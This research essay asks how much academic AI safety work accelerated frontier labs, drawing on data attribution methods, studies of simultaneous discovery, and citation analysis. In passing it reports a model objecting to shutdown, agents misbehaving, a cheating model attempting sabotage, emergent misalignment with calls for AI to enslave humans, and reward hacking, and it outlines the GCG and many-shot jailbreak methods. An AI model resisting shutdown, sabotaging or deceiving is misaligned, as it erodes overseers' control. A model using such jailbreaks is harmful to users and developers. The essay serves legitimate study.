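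To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the images in a standard training set the wrong label, then ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking. Influence functions and another earlier method each ranked fewer than half of them that high. The team applied influence functions only to the last layer because the Hessian for the whole network required too much computation, and it restricted TracIn to the last layer too.

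TracIn also differs from influence functions in that it scores each copy of a repeated text by what the model learned from that copy. Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example were missing, so a text that appears twice in the training data may get a low score, since deleting one copy would change little.

The method looks independent of the academic work, because the fundamental theorem of calculus inspired it. The question was less independent, since Garima and colleagues took both the rival methods and the mislabelling test from earlier papers, including Koh and Liang's. But a company that trains on millions of labelled examples would want to find the bad ones even if it didn't know about influence functions.

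A second Google team returned to using the Hessian in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021). They started from Koh and Liang's formula and used a mathematical technique from 1951 to find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, then kept only those. This made the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the iterative method and let them apply it to a model with 300 million parameters, the record that Anthropic later broke. They were also looking for noisy and mislabelled data. They borrowed the formula and the question but developed the speed-up themselves, without drawing on K-FAC.

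Their approach might have struggled with much larger models. It uses up to 200 directions, each with one number per model parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, 200 directions would take about 10 trillion numbers, which a lab could store but would find awkward to use.

Google DeepMind published the TrackStar method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used it to search all 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. The first author was a student at the University of California, San Diego, working at Google.

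| Study | Led from | Largest model (parameters) | Training data searched | What it did about the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schioppa and colleagues | Google | 300 million | 14 million images | Kept the directions of sharpest curvature |
| Grosse and colleagues | Anthropic, with Toronto | 52 billion | About 10 million texts | Used EK-FAC |
| Chang and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 8 billion | 365 million texts | Compressed the gradients first, then approximated it |

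By this time the academic and company lines of research had merged. TrackStar's name combines TracIn with TRAK, an academic method from 2023. TrackStar uses TRAK's approximation of the Hessian and the TracIn paper's way of compressing gradients, and Chang and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as among the work closest to theirs. So neither TrackStar's method nor the question it addressed was independent of academic work.

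However, TRAK, the academic method, didn't work at this scale until Google changed it. One test was to find sentences that state a given fact, with a score of 1 if a correct sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 when picking from about 300 candidates, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues traced most of the failure to two details of how TRAK handles gradients, both of which are different in TrackStar, Google's version.

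The TrackStar paper reported that an old-fashioned keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but worse at finding texts that make the model more likely to produce it. A lab that only wanted to know where a fact appears in its data could therefore have managed without influence functions.

### Could academics have done it without a lab?

By the end of 2022 academics had the formula, the approximation and the people to combine them, but they lacked a 52-billion-parameter model and its training data. Computing power may have been less of a barrier than it seems. A common rule of thumb is that computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Gradients for 10 million texts of 512 tokens each would therefore take about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or several thousand hours on a single data-centre chip of the time. A well-funded university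 group could have afforded that, though the full study needed much more, including the engineering to spread such a large model over many chips.

A university group could probably have published a version of the study using a smaller model in 2023, since EleutherAI, a nonprofit, had released a 20-billion-parameter model trained on public data in 2022. The results might have been less striking, because the 52-billion-parameter model gave the clearest ones, but the study would have established the method.

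In 2024, academics used LoGra to trace the behaviour of models with billions of parameters to training data. LoGra compresses gradients so that researchers can store and reuse them. Chang and colleagues point out that it was used to search only a small part of the training data for fewer than 100 answers, and that its compression is equivalent to one already in Google's TracIn paper. LoGra is imperfect evidence of what academics could do alone, because Bae and Grosse worked on it after doing the Anthropic study.

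Bao and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, then addressed a limit that Grosse and colleagues had acknowledged. They extended the EK-FAC method to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to data from its original training, and tried it on an open model with 3 billion parameters. They say they took the idea of using EK-FAC from the Anthropic study, so here the lab's work saved academics time.

By September 2026, model size no longer stopped academics from running attribution methods. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a team from the University of Illinois with one author at Google, ran several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four chips. But they were testing speed, and used only 512 short passages from Wikipedia. Anthropic had searched about 20,000 times as many texts. The models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose training data is not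 public. Academics still can't trace a commercial model's behaviour to documents that only its developer has.

The academic methods and the lab's models were complements. The academics could have demonstrated the method without Anthropic, but they needed its models to explain why a prototype of Claude objected to being shut down.

### What labs do with data attribution now

Anthropic has kept investing in this work. Roger Grosse's University of Toronto page lists him as a professor there and a member of Anthropic's technical staff, where he focuses on training data attribution. He also supervises junior researchers from outside the company, and his page at MATS, a research training programme, lists projects on improving attribution methods or using them to study alignment.

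Anthropic has published much less about using influence functions on its own products. The index of its *Alignment Science Blog* up to July 2026 has only two entries that mention them, both from August 2023. Several later entries describe research that tested how training data affects a model by changing the data. In January 2025 Anthropic trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking to see whether this made the models more likely to do it. That August it reported removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data. An index of short summaries could easily miss internal use, but a tool central to Anthropic's safety work would probably have appeared in it more often.

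In May 2026 Anthropic investigated almost the same question as the shutdown study, namely which part of training had led Claude models to misbehave when acting as agents. It considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from another part of training, and whether safety training had left a gap. It concluded that a gap was largely responsible, because nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. A company can reach such a conclusion by examining whole categories of training data, without scoring individual documents.

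Labs have also found ways to score documents with less computation. Anthropic's research on "persona vectors", which are patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as malice, included a technique that ranks training examples by how they relate to such a pattern. In February 2026 *Concept Influence*, a paper from the nonprofit FAR.AI, showed that this technique is a rough approximation of a type of influence function and runs more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods. Anthropic had reached something close to data attribution by studying a model's internals, though by then it had employed experts on influence functions for years.

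Labs may also be cautious because the scores are often wrong. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow the course of training, such as TracIn. These methods assume a simpler training procedure than developers use. On GPT-2, correcting for this raised the correlation between predicted and true influence from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test. With a larger model, the corrected correlation was as low as 0.28. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, also found limited faithfulness and warns that they may attribute behaviour to the wrong data.

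Even with a correct score, developers may not know what to do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small model less toxic by using EK-FAC to find the documents responsible. Removing the worst 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores partly reflected common words and isolated oddities in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and targeted short runs of words instead of whole documents, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters.

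*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reported a similar result for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Training on the high-scoring examples produced more misbehaviour than training on the low-scoring ones, so the scores reflected a real difference between the examples. But the researchers could not work out what made the high-scoring examples worse.

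### How long labs would have taken

Without any academic work on data attribution, a lab would probably still have had a way to trace a multi-billion-parameter model's answers to its training data within one to two years of August 2023. Google had a commercial reason to build such a method, and TracIn needed little more than calculus. TrackStar arrived 14 months after the Anthropic study, and might have taken up to a year longer without TRAK and the other academic work it drew on. An average wait of 18 months gives an expected acceleration of about 17 months over five years, the same as for goal misgeneralization.

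The delay would have been shorter if a crude method counts as tracing behaviour to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose representations in the model are most similar to that of the model's answer, because inverting the Hessian was intractable at that scale. The paper calls this a proxy for influence and does not claim that the passages caused the answer. Any lab could have built something similar in 2023.

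The delay to Anthropic's method would have been longer. Suppose first that the academic papers existed but Grosse, Bae and Anil never went to Anthropic. Koh and Liang's paper and EK-FAC were both public by 2018, and labs had a good reason to combine them once OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. No lab did so in the three years before the Toronto group's study. If the chance of a lab doing so had been constant over time, with an average wait of one year, the probability of three years passing without it would be about 5%. With an average wait of two years it would be 22%, and with four years 47%.

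Bae and colleagues' 2022 paper probably made the idea more attractive, so the earlier gap may overstate how long a lab would have needed after the paper appeared. One to three years seems a fair guess. Assuming an average wait of two years, the three researchers' move to Anthropic sped up the result by an expected 22 months or so.

If the academic papers had never existed either, a lab would have needed to develop the influence formula for neural networks, a workable approximation of the Hessian, and an explanation of why the results didn't match retraining. Labs have plenty of people who could do each of these. But Google's researchers chose other ways around the Hessian in 2020, 2021 and 2024, the last time when they already knew about the Anthropic study, so labs would not necessarily have arrived at the same method. If the average wait were five years, the expected acceleration would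 be a little over three years. A lab might well never have built this method, because it could have answered many of the same questions by changing the training data and observing the effect.

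## What do simultaneous discoveries and publication dates show?

Estimating how soon a lab would have followed the academics has so far meant judging one case at a time. Sociologists have asked the same question about science in general for over a century, mostly by collecting discoveries that two or more people made independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of these in a paper called *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

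The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument furthest. He called discoveries of this kind "multiples" and those that only one person or team makes "singletons". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a series of blog posts, quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that look like singletons. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. John Hedley Brooke explained in the London Review of Books that Merton also took scientists' worry about being first as a sign that a singleton is just a multiple that one person finished before the others could.

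If Merton was right, the labs would have reached the academics' results eventually, provided enough competent people worked on the same problems. With too few, he wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), a discovery "may become anything but inevitable". Nobody knows how many it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time because, as Merton pointed out, we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. For example, the Google DeepMind team that looked for a jailbreak search in June 2023 and didn't find one would not appear on any list of multiples.

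### What lists of twins leave out

Two discoveries listed as simultaneous may not be the same discovery, or may not be independent. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on a database of over 40 million journal articles. They picked 12,564 highly cited papers that later work tended to cite in place of an earlier paper, and counted those that replaced the same earlier paper as multiples. One of their examples is the double helix. They say that Franklin and Gosling proposed it independently of Watson and Crick, and that both pairs displaced an incorrect three-stranded model. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model. By the same method, GCG and a later jailbreak search could count as multiples if both replaced AutoPrompt in citations, even if one had copied the other.

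Chance alone also produces twin discoveries. Suppose researchers solve each of many problems once on average, and only luck decides which ones they solve. The number of independent solutions per problem then follows a Poisson distribution, in which 37% of problems get no solution, 37% get one and 26% get two or more. Anyone looking for twins would find plenty, even though more than a third of the problems would remain unsolved.

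Li and colleagues found that real multiples don't fit this distribution. A few discoveries had far more discoverers than it predicts, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's 264 cases. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but they studied only breakthroughs that somebody had made, so they couldn't count the ones that everybody missed. Their data fit the more modest conclusion that only a minority of problems attract many researchers.

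Lists of simultaneous discoveries also miss some cases, because people often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it. This makes discoveries look less inevitable than they are.

### Races that nobody knew about

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified some of these losing projects in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require structural biologists to deposit their results in a public database before publication. The database hides each result until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure while both results are hidden, neither can have copied the other's result from the database.

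Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. Since the losers had already finished their work, the results would almost certainly have appeared without the winners. We lack this kind of proof for GCG or goal misgeneralization, and even in a field with well-defined targets, it exists for only about 5% of projects.

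Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The real figure was about 3%. This overestimate is a reason to be careful with statements like Zou and colleagues' that any dedicated team could have discovered their techniques. AI researchers may judge their competition more accurately, though, since they share unfinished work more freely than structural biologists do.

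The management scholar Michaël Bikard used a program to search biomedicine for simultaneous discoveries, or "twins". It looks for pairs of papers that other authors repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets, and it found 10,927 pairs. He mainly wanted to compare what happens to the same idea in different surroundings, as twin studies do with people. His count is a poor guide to how common twins are, because the program can find them only among papers with enough citations.

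In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy used studies like these to estimate how likely it is that someone else would eventually make a discovery. Several of them suggest that a typical project has a 2% to 3% chance of being scooped. If that chance applies every year, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas attract more people, so their chance of being scooped should be higher. If it were 10% per year, to take an illustrative figure, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years would fall to 12%.

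We can check the estimates for the three cases against these figures. The estimate for goal misgeneralization, an average wait of 18 months, implies a 49% chance per year that a lab publishes the result, nearly five times Clancy's figure for an important idea. At Clancy's 10% per year, the expected acceleration over five years would be 3.9 years instead of 17 months. There were good reasons to expect labs to be quicker than that, since a description of the experiment was public and one of the people who had proposed it worked at DeepMind. Still, the comparison suggests that the 18-month estimate may be too short.

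Clancy also describes what happened when politics split scientists into separate communities. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in the United States could help. He later learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked a lot on problems of that kind. Frontier labs and universities are much less isolated than that, because they read each other's papers, but these cases show that large groups of capable people don't always find the same things.

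### Sparse autoencoders

The closest twins between academics and a frontier lab concern a method for reading a language model's internal activity. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Many of these patterns, called features, have a recognizable meaning. In its basic form, training minimizes:

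‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes using too many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, none of them at a frontier lab, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in mid-September 2023. Anthropic's Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* about three weeks later. The outside team used small open models, while Anthropic studied a tiny model of its own in much more detail and trained its autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the model's activity. Anthropic could not have planned, run and written up that project in three weeks, so its work must have been well under way when the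 outside team published.

The two groups also both started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic study of how networks represent more features than they have neurons. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders had independently investigated sparse autoencoders in response to it. Both groups relied on older academic work too. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding to model vision in the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues had applied a related method to language models in 2021.

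The outsiders' lead was longer if measured from their first public results. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London startup, posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, nearly ten months before Anthropic's paper, which cites it. Anthropic may have begun its work before the report appeared, or may have learned something from it. The final papers alone suggest an academic lead of weeks, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic would have needed much longer to get its results without the outsiders.

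### Emergent misalignment

The publication dates look similar for emergent misalignment, but the history is different. In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues, who were also outside the frontier labs, reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and even suggested that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

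OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* in June, less than four months later. Its researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature associated with morally dubious characters, and showed that strengthening or weakening it changed how badly the model behaved. They presented the work as an explanation of what Betley and colleagues had found, and did not claim an independent discovery. The four months therefore measure how quickly OpenAI could follow up a published result. OpenAI would probably have taken longer to find the effect by itself.

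OpenAI had plenty of opportunity to find the effect, since it ran the fine-tuning service that the outsiders used. But the outsiders had not been looking for it, and few people seem to have expected it. Before publishing, the outsiders asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without saying which were real, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. Clancy argues that discoveries like this, whose importance nobody sees in advance, are the least likely to have a backup discoverer.

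A lab might have come across emergent misalignment anyway while studying reward hacking. Anthropic's November 2025 study, in which a model that learned to cheat also attempted sabotage, came nine months after the outsiders' paper. But the study used the term "emergent misalignment" in its title, so its researchers already knew about the effect. Nine months to two years seems a reasonable guess for how long the labs would have taken to find it on their own.

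### Twins between labs

In 2026 different labs also began to make the same discoveries at about the same time, in mathematics and computer science. One of these concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be met at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponentially long in the worst case. A famous earlier case concerned satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow separately proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes this proof among its examples.

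OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on October 26, 2026, that their AI models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The two results are similar. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that counts the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. OpenAI's algorithm does the same for conditions with any fixed number of variables, not just three, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Neither algorithm has any practical use. Szeider calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

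Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement could have revealed the idea. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) also reports this date. The date supports Anthropic's independence, but it doesn't show whether the companies tied, as the announcements alone would suggest, or which was first, because OpenAI's model may have found its own proof even earlier.

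Companies can also announce results at about the same time even if they made the discoveries at different times, because a company that already has a result has a strong incentive to publish as soon as a rival does. The online record of Anthropic's paper is dated October 27, but the timestamp corresponds to the late evening of October 26 in California. Whatever the reason for that timing, two releases on the same day are weak evidence that the discoveries were equally close together.

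Another pair of matching results came on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in a blog post that month. This is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP, and had been open since the late 1970s. Two such pairs in a month suggest that if one lab didn't solve a famous problem with checkable answers, another now would. They are much weaker evidence about a result such as emergent misalignment, which nobody had listed as an open problem.

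Independence has also become harder to establish. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians at the company had directed 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public. OpenAI said the effort had begun on September 1, a week before the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But questions arose about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

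Axios asked whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work. The same worry would apply to a safety researcher who develops an idea with a lab's chatbot and later sees the lab publish something similar. Neither side could easily prove where the lab's idea came from.

### What a publication date hides

The gap between two publication dates mixes the order of discovery with how long each group took to publish:

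apparent academic lead = lead in finding the result + lab's publication delay − academics' publication delay

Suppose a lab finds something two months before a university group does, but takes eight months to publish it while the university group takes one. The academics then appear to be five months ahead. That figure correctly measures how much sooner their paper gave people outside the lab the result, but it gives the wrong estimate of when the lab would have known.

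Labs can delay publication for months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. Blocking such a paper or waiting for a fix would have delayed publication of a lab's version of GCG.

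Results that a lab never publishes exaggerate the academic lead even more, because the lab appears never to have found them. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on AI's economic harms, which suggests that withholding isn't limited to security.

Projects that a lab drops after reading an academic paper have the same effect, since they leave no publication. Patents give a rough idea of how often this happens. Clancy cites a study of the US patent office's switch to disclosing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted a patent. After the switch, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Most of the overlap continued, so publication stops only some duplicate work.

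A lab that continues its work after an academic paper appears may take longer to publish than it otherwise would have. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race after collecting their data but before depositing a result took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. Many had used the time to add further structures or say more about what the protein does. If a lab expanded its paper in the same way, the paper would come out later, and the academics would seem further ahead than they were.

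A group may also publish first because it spent less time checking its work, which exaggerates its lead. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the most promising protein structures attracted more competition, and that scientists completed them faster but at lower quality.

Other factors make the academic lead look shorter than it was. When a lab reads a paper and quickly publishes a follow-up, as OpenAI did with emergent misalignment, it seems to have been close behind. The same happens when a lab learns of a result from a draft, a talk or a new employee. People also remember the results that both academics and labs reached, and rarely count those that a lab could have found but missed.

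Publication delay also weakens some of the evidence from the three cases. For GCG, an average wait of six months gave only a 19% chance of the labs' ten-month silence. But if labs took six months on average to find the attack and another six to publish it, the silence shows only that no lab found it in the first four months. That had a 51% chance of happening, so the silence is hardly evidence against a fast lab.

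Publication delays weaken the evidence on goal misgeneralization less. Nobody published the experiment for 20 months after Hubinger proposed it, and the same six-month delay would raise the probability of a gap that long from 4% to only 10%. The delay was probably shorter than six months, because most of the gap came before the labs began restricting publication in about 2022, and the companies had little reason to withhold a result about an agent that ran past a coin.

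## What do labs' citations show about academic influence?

Publication dates can show that academics published a result first, but not whether a lab went on to use it. The citations in a lab's own papers look more promising, because researchers are supposed to cite the work they build on. To learn what the lab took from academics, one also has to look at what each of those citations is for. Citations of the lab's papers show only how often other researchers mention them.

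### Citations that labs receive

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, counts citations to 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six US universities produced 795 of the papers and five companies produced 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did.

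For Anthropic and OpenAI, this lead is specific to safety. Across all generative AI research, Stanford received 19,701 citations, more than OpenAI's 17,709 or Anthropic's 8,127. But OpenAI's total came from 64 papers, compared with 828 for Stanford. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for topic, coming from a company raises a paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1% from 2% or less to around 9%.

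These citation counts measure attention, which is different from dependence. For example, the GCG paper cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in its first paragraph to explain how companies train their models to behave. That adds to OpenAI's total, although the rest of the GCG paper is about defeating such training. The academics depended on the labs for something to attack, but the citation doesn't show whether OpenAI depended on academics.

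A lab could lead these rankings even if all its ideas came from universities, if other researchers cited the lab's polished version instead of the original. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't account for originality, and that in many areas academics establish the basic concepts that companies then apply and refine.

A single paper can also change the totals substantially. The data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations, all of which would be credited to OpenAI. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for generative AI by nearly three-quarters.

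The sample also omits most of the outsiders in the three cases. Its six universities include Carnegie Mellon but not Toronto, Cambridge, Tübingen or Edinburgh, and it has no nonprofits or volunteer programmes. For every institution except OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization has none of the search terms in its title or abstract, so the search would probably have missed it.

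### How counting authors divides the credit for GCG

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting for much of their analysis. Each institution gets a share of a paper and its citations equal to its share of the authors. They count an author with several affiliations only once, under one of the eleven institutions in the sample if possible.

The December 2023 version of the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues has six authors, of whom three were at Carnegie Mellon, two at Google DeepMind and one at the Center for AI Safety. The original version appears to have lacked the two from Google DeepMind. The table shows how each version would divide 1,000 citations.

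| Institution | Original version, four authors | December 2023 version, six authors |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 750 | 500 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 333 |
| Center for AI Safety | 250 | 167 |

Adding two authors to the paper after the discovery moves a third of the credit to a frontier lab. The Center for AI Safety's share is not assigned to anyone, because the sample doesn't include the Center.

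This happens throughout the data. Fractional counting cuts the number of safety papers by 45% for the universities, from 795 to 438, and by 33% for the companies, from 383 to 255. One likely reason is that more of the university papers have co-authors at institutions outside the sample, whose share of the credit is not counted.

Fractional counting also treats all authors as equal contributors. Anthropic's influence-function study has 17 authors, and the three who list the University of Toronto as an affiliation were its core research contributors. The sample excludes Toronto, so academia gets no credit for the study. Even if Toronto were included, an equal split would give it at most 18%.

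### What labs' own citations are for

A lab paper may cite academic work as a method it uses, an experiment it repeats, a baseline for comparison or background. A citation count doesn't distinguish between these uses. Lab papers on the same subjects as the three academic results probably rely on academic work more than most lab papers do, but even they use it in very different ways.

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* cites the academic paper by Langosco and colleagues as background and tries to improve on its definition of goal misgeneralization. DeepMind's definition covers any learning system, not only agents that learn by trial and error. It also requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, which the academic definition does not, so an agent that runs past a coin because it can't reach it wouldn't count as an example of goal misgeneralization.

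DeepMind's researchers also repeated the experiment with the moved coin, using a different training algorithm, and got the same result. They then made the coin invisible, and the agent scored almost exactly as before. This suggests the agent had only hit the coin by chance on its way to the end of the level. They also found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins throughout the level.

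DeepMind's paper engages with the academic paper about as closely as one paper can with another, but the replication is in an appendix and none of the five main examples uses CoinRun. Without the academic paper, DeepMind's would have lacked an appendix section and a definition to improve on. We can't tell from the citations whether DeepMind's researchers would have written about the subject at all in 2022 without the volunteers' example to build on.

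The same appendix cites older academic work on image classifiers. One classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, and another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. DeepMind's researchers reinterpret both results as goal misgeneralization, a term that didn't exist when the academics published their work. A citation count would include these papers as academic influence, but the cited researchers contributed examples rather than the idea.

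Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for technical AI safety relies on the idea much more heavily. It names goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as the two possible sources of misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something its developers didn't intend. A citation count doesn't show the difference between this and a passing mention. But the plan's first author, Rohin Shah, knew the idea before the volunteers tested it, so the plan is weak evidence that the company learned about it because of them.

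In the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues, the labels are clearer because academic work fills every role.

| Role | Academic work | What Anthropic's study did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | EK-FAC | Used it to approximate the Hessian |
| Yardstick | The quantity that Bae and colleagues defined in 2022 | Measured how accurate its estimates were |
| Baseline | LiSSA, the usual iterative method | Compared its speed and accuracy with EK-FAC's |
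| Background | A survey of data attribution | Referred readers to it for a fuller overview |

Removing the survey would change nothing. Without LiSSA, it would be harder to show that EK-FAC was an improvement, but the main findings would still hold. Without EK-FAC, the team would have needed another way to handle the Hessian. Yet each of these works adds one to a citation count, as does Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, which the study cites more than ten times for several purposes.

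The citations to K-FAC and the yardstick are also self-citations, since Grosse co-wrote the first and Bae co-wrote the second. Researchers often exclude self-citations from citation counts because authors can use them to inflate their totals. Excluding them here would remove two of the clearest examples of the paper drawing on academic work.

The lab documents that cite GCG seem to depend on it less. Anthropic's 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking describes an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which a chatbot obeys harmful requests. Its researchers also tested whether the attack worked better when combined with text made using GCG, an academic method, but their attack also works on its own. *GPT-Red* cites both GCG and DeepMind's red-teaming work, so the citation alone doesn't show which mattered more.

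System cards, the reports that labs publish about the safety of particular models, are harder to use. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 came out four months before the GCG paper, so it couldn't have cited it. Some later cards have no reference list, and Strauss and colleagues leave system cards out of their count. Yet these documents describe tests that affect real products. Anthropic's safety results for Claude Mythos 5 included a score on a benchmark from Gray Swan, Kolter's startup. A count of citations to the GCG paper would miss any influence that reached Anthropic this way.

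### How often a citation marks an influence

Outsiders who label citations have to guess what the authors were thinking. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) instead surveyed 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about 17,154 of the references in their own papers. The researchers said 54% of these references had little or no influence on their work.

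*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording of the answers. The lowest, "very minor influence", meant that the citing paper would have been very similar without the reference. A major influence affected a core part of the work, such as the choice of method, and a very major one motivated the whole project. Authors had found about 58% of the references before their project began or early in it, and the rest after they had made many of the important choices.

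Highly cited papers were more likely to have influenced the work that cited them. The chance that a reference had a major or very major influence was 6.2% if it had a single citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000, and 20.6% if it had 10,000. So one lab citation of a well-known academic paper is weak evidence of influence, but several are stronger evidence. If ten lab papers cited a paper with 1,000 citations, and the chances were independent, there would be an 82% chance that it had a major influence on at least one of them.

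The chances probably aren't independent, since papers from the same lab often share authors and references. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports a small survey in which 11% of researchers admitted copying citations from another paper's reference list, and 46% said they cited work because its authors were popular.

A paper's popularity also affects whether people read it. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some of the researchers each reference's citation count and hid it from the others. Seeing a low count made researchers rate a paper's quality lower. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how this can create a feedback loop, in which researchers choose highly cited papers to read and then cite them. Some of the labs' lead in safety citations may therefore come from the lead they already had.

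Companies may also pay less attention to a paper because it comes from a university. Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, tested this using twin papers on 39 discoveries, each published at around the same time by at least one academic team and one industrial team. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper in later patents than its industrial twin. Bikard argues that they expect academic work to be less useful to them and less likely to replicate.

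Bikard also interviewed 50 scientists and inventors, and concluded that the citations reflected which papers the inventors had paid attention to. If so, the academic papers did have less influence, and the inventors got the same knowledge from industry. The missing citations are therefore evidence of wasted academic work at least as much as of labs' unacknowledged debts to academics.

Bikard's finding may not apply strongly to frontier labs either. Bikard studied people who file patents, whereas the labs' researchers often come from universities, read the same preprints as academics and publish papers themselves. Companies also give some academics more attention than others. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Bikard and Marx, 2019) found that companies give disproportionate attention to academic discoveries made in places with a lot of commercial research. That could favour Berkeley, which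 is close to several labs, over a volunteer programme with no fixed home. *Standing on the Shoulders of (Male) Giants*, which also used simultaneous discoveries, found that papers by women received 37% fewer citations in patents than papers by men.

### Debts without citations

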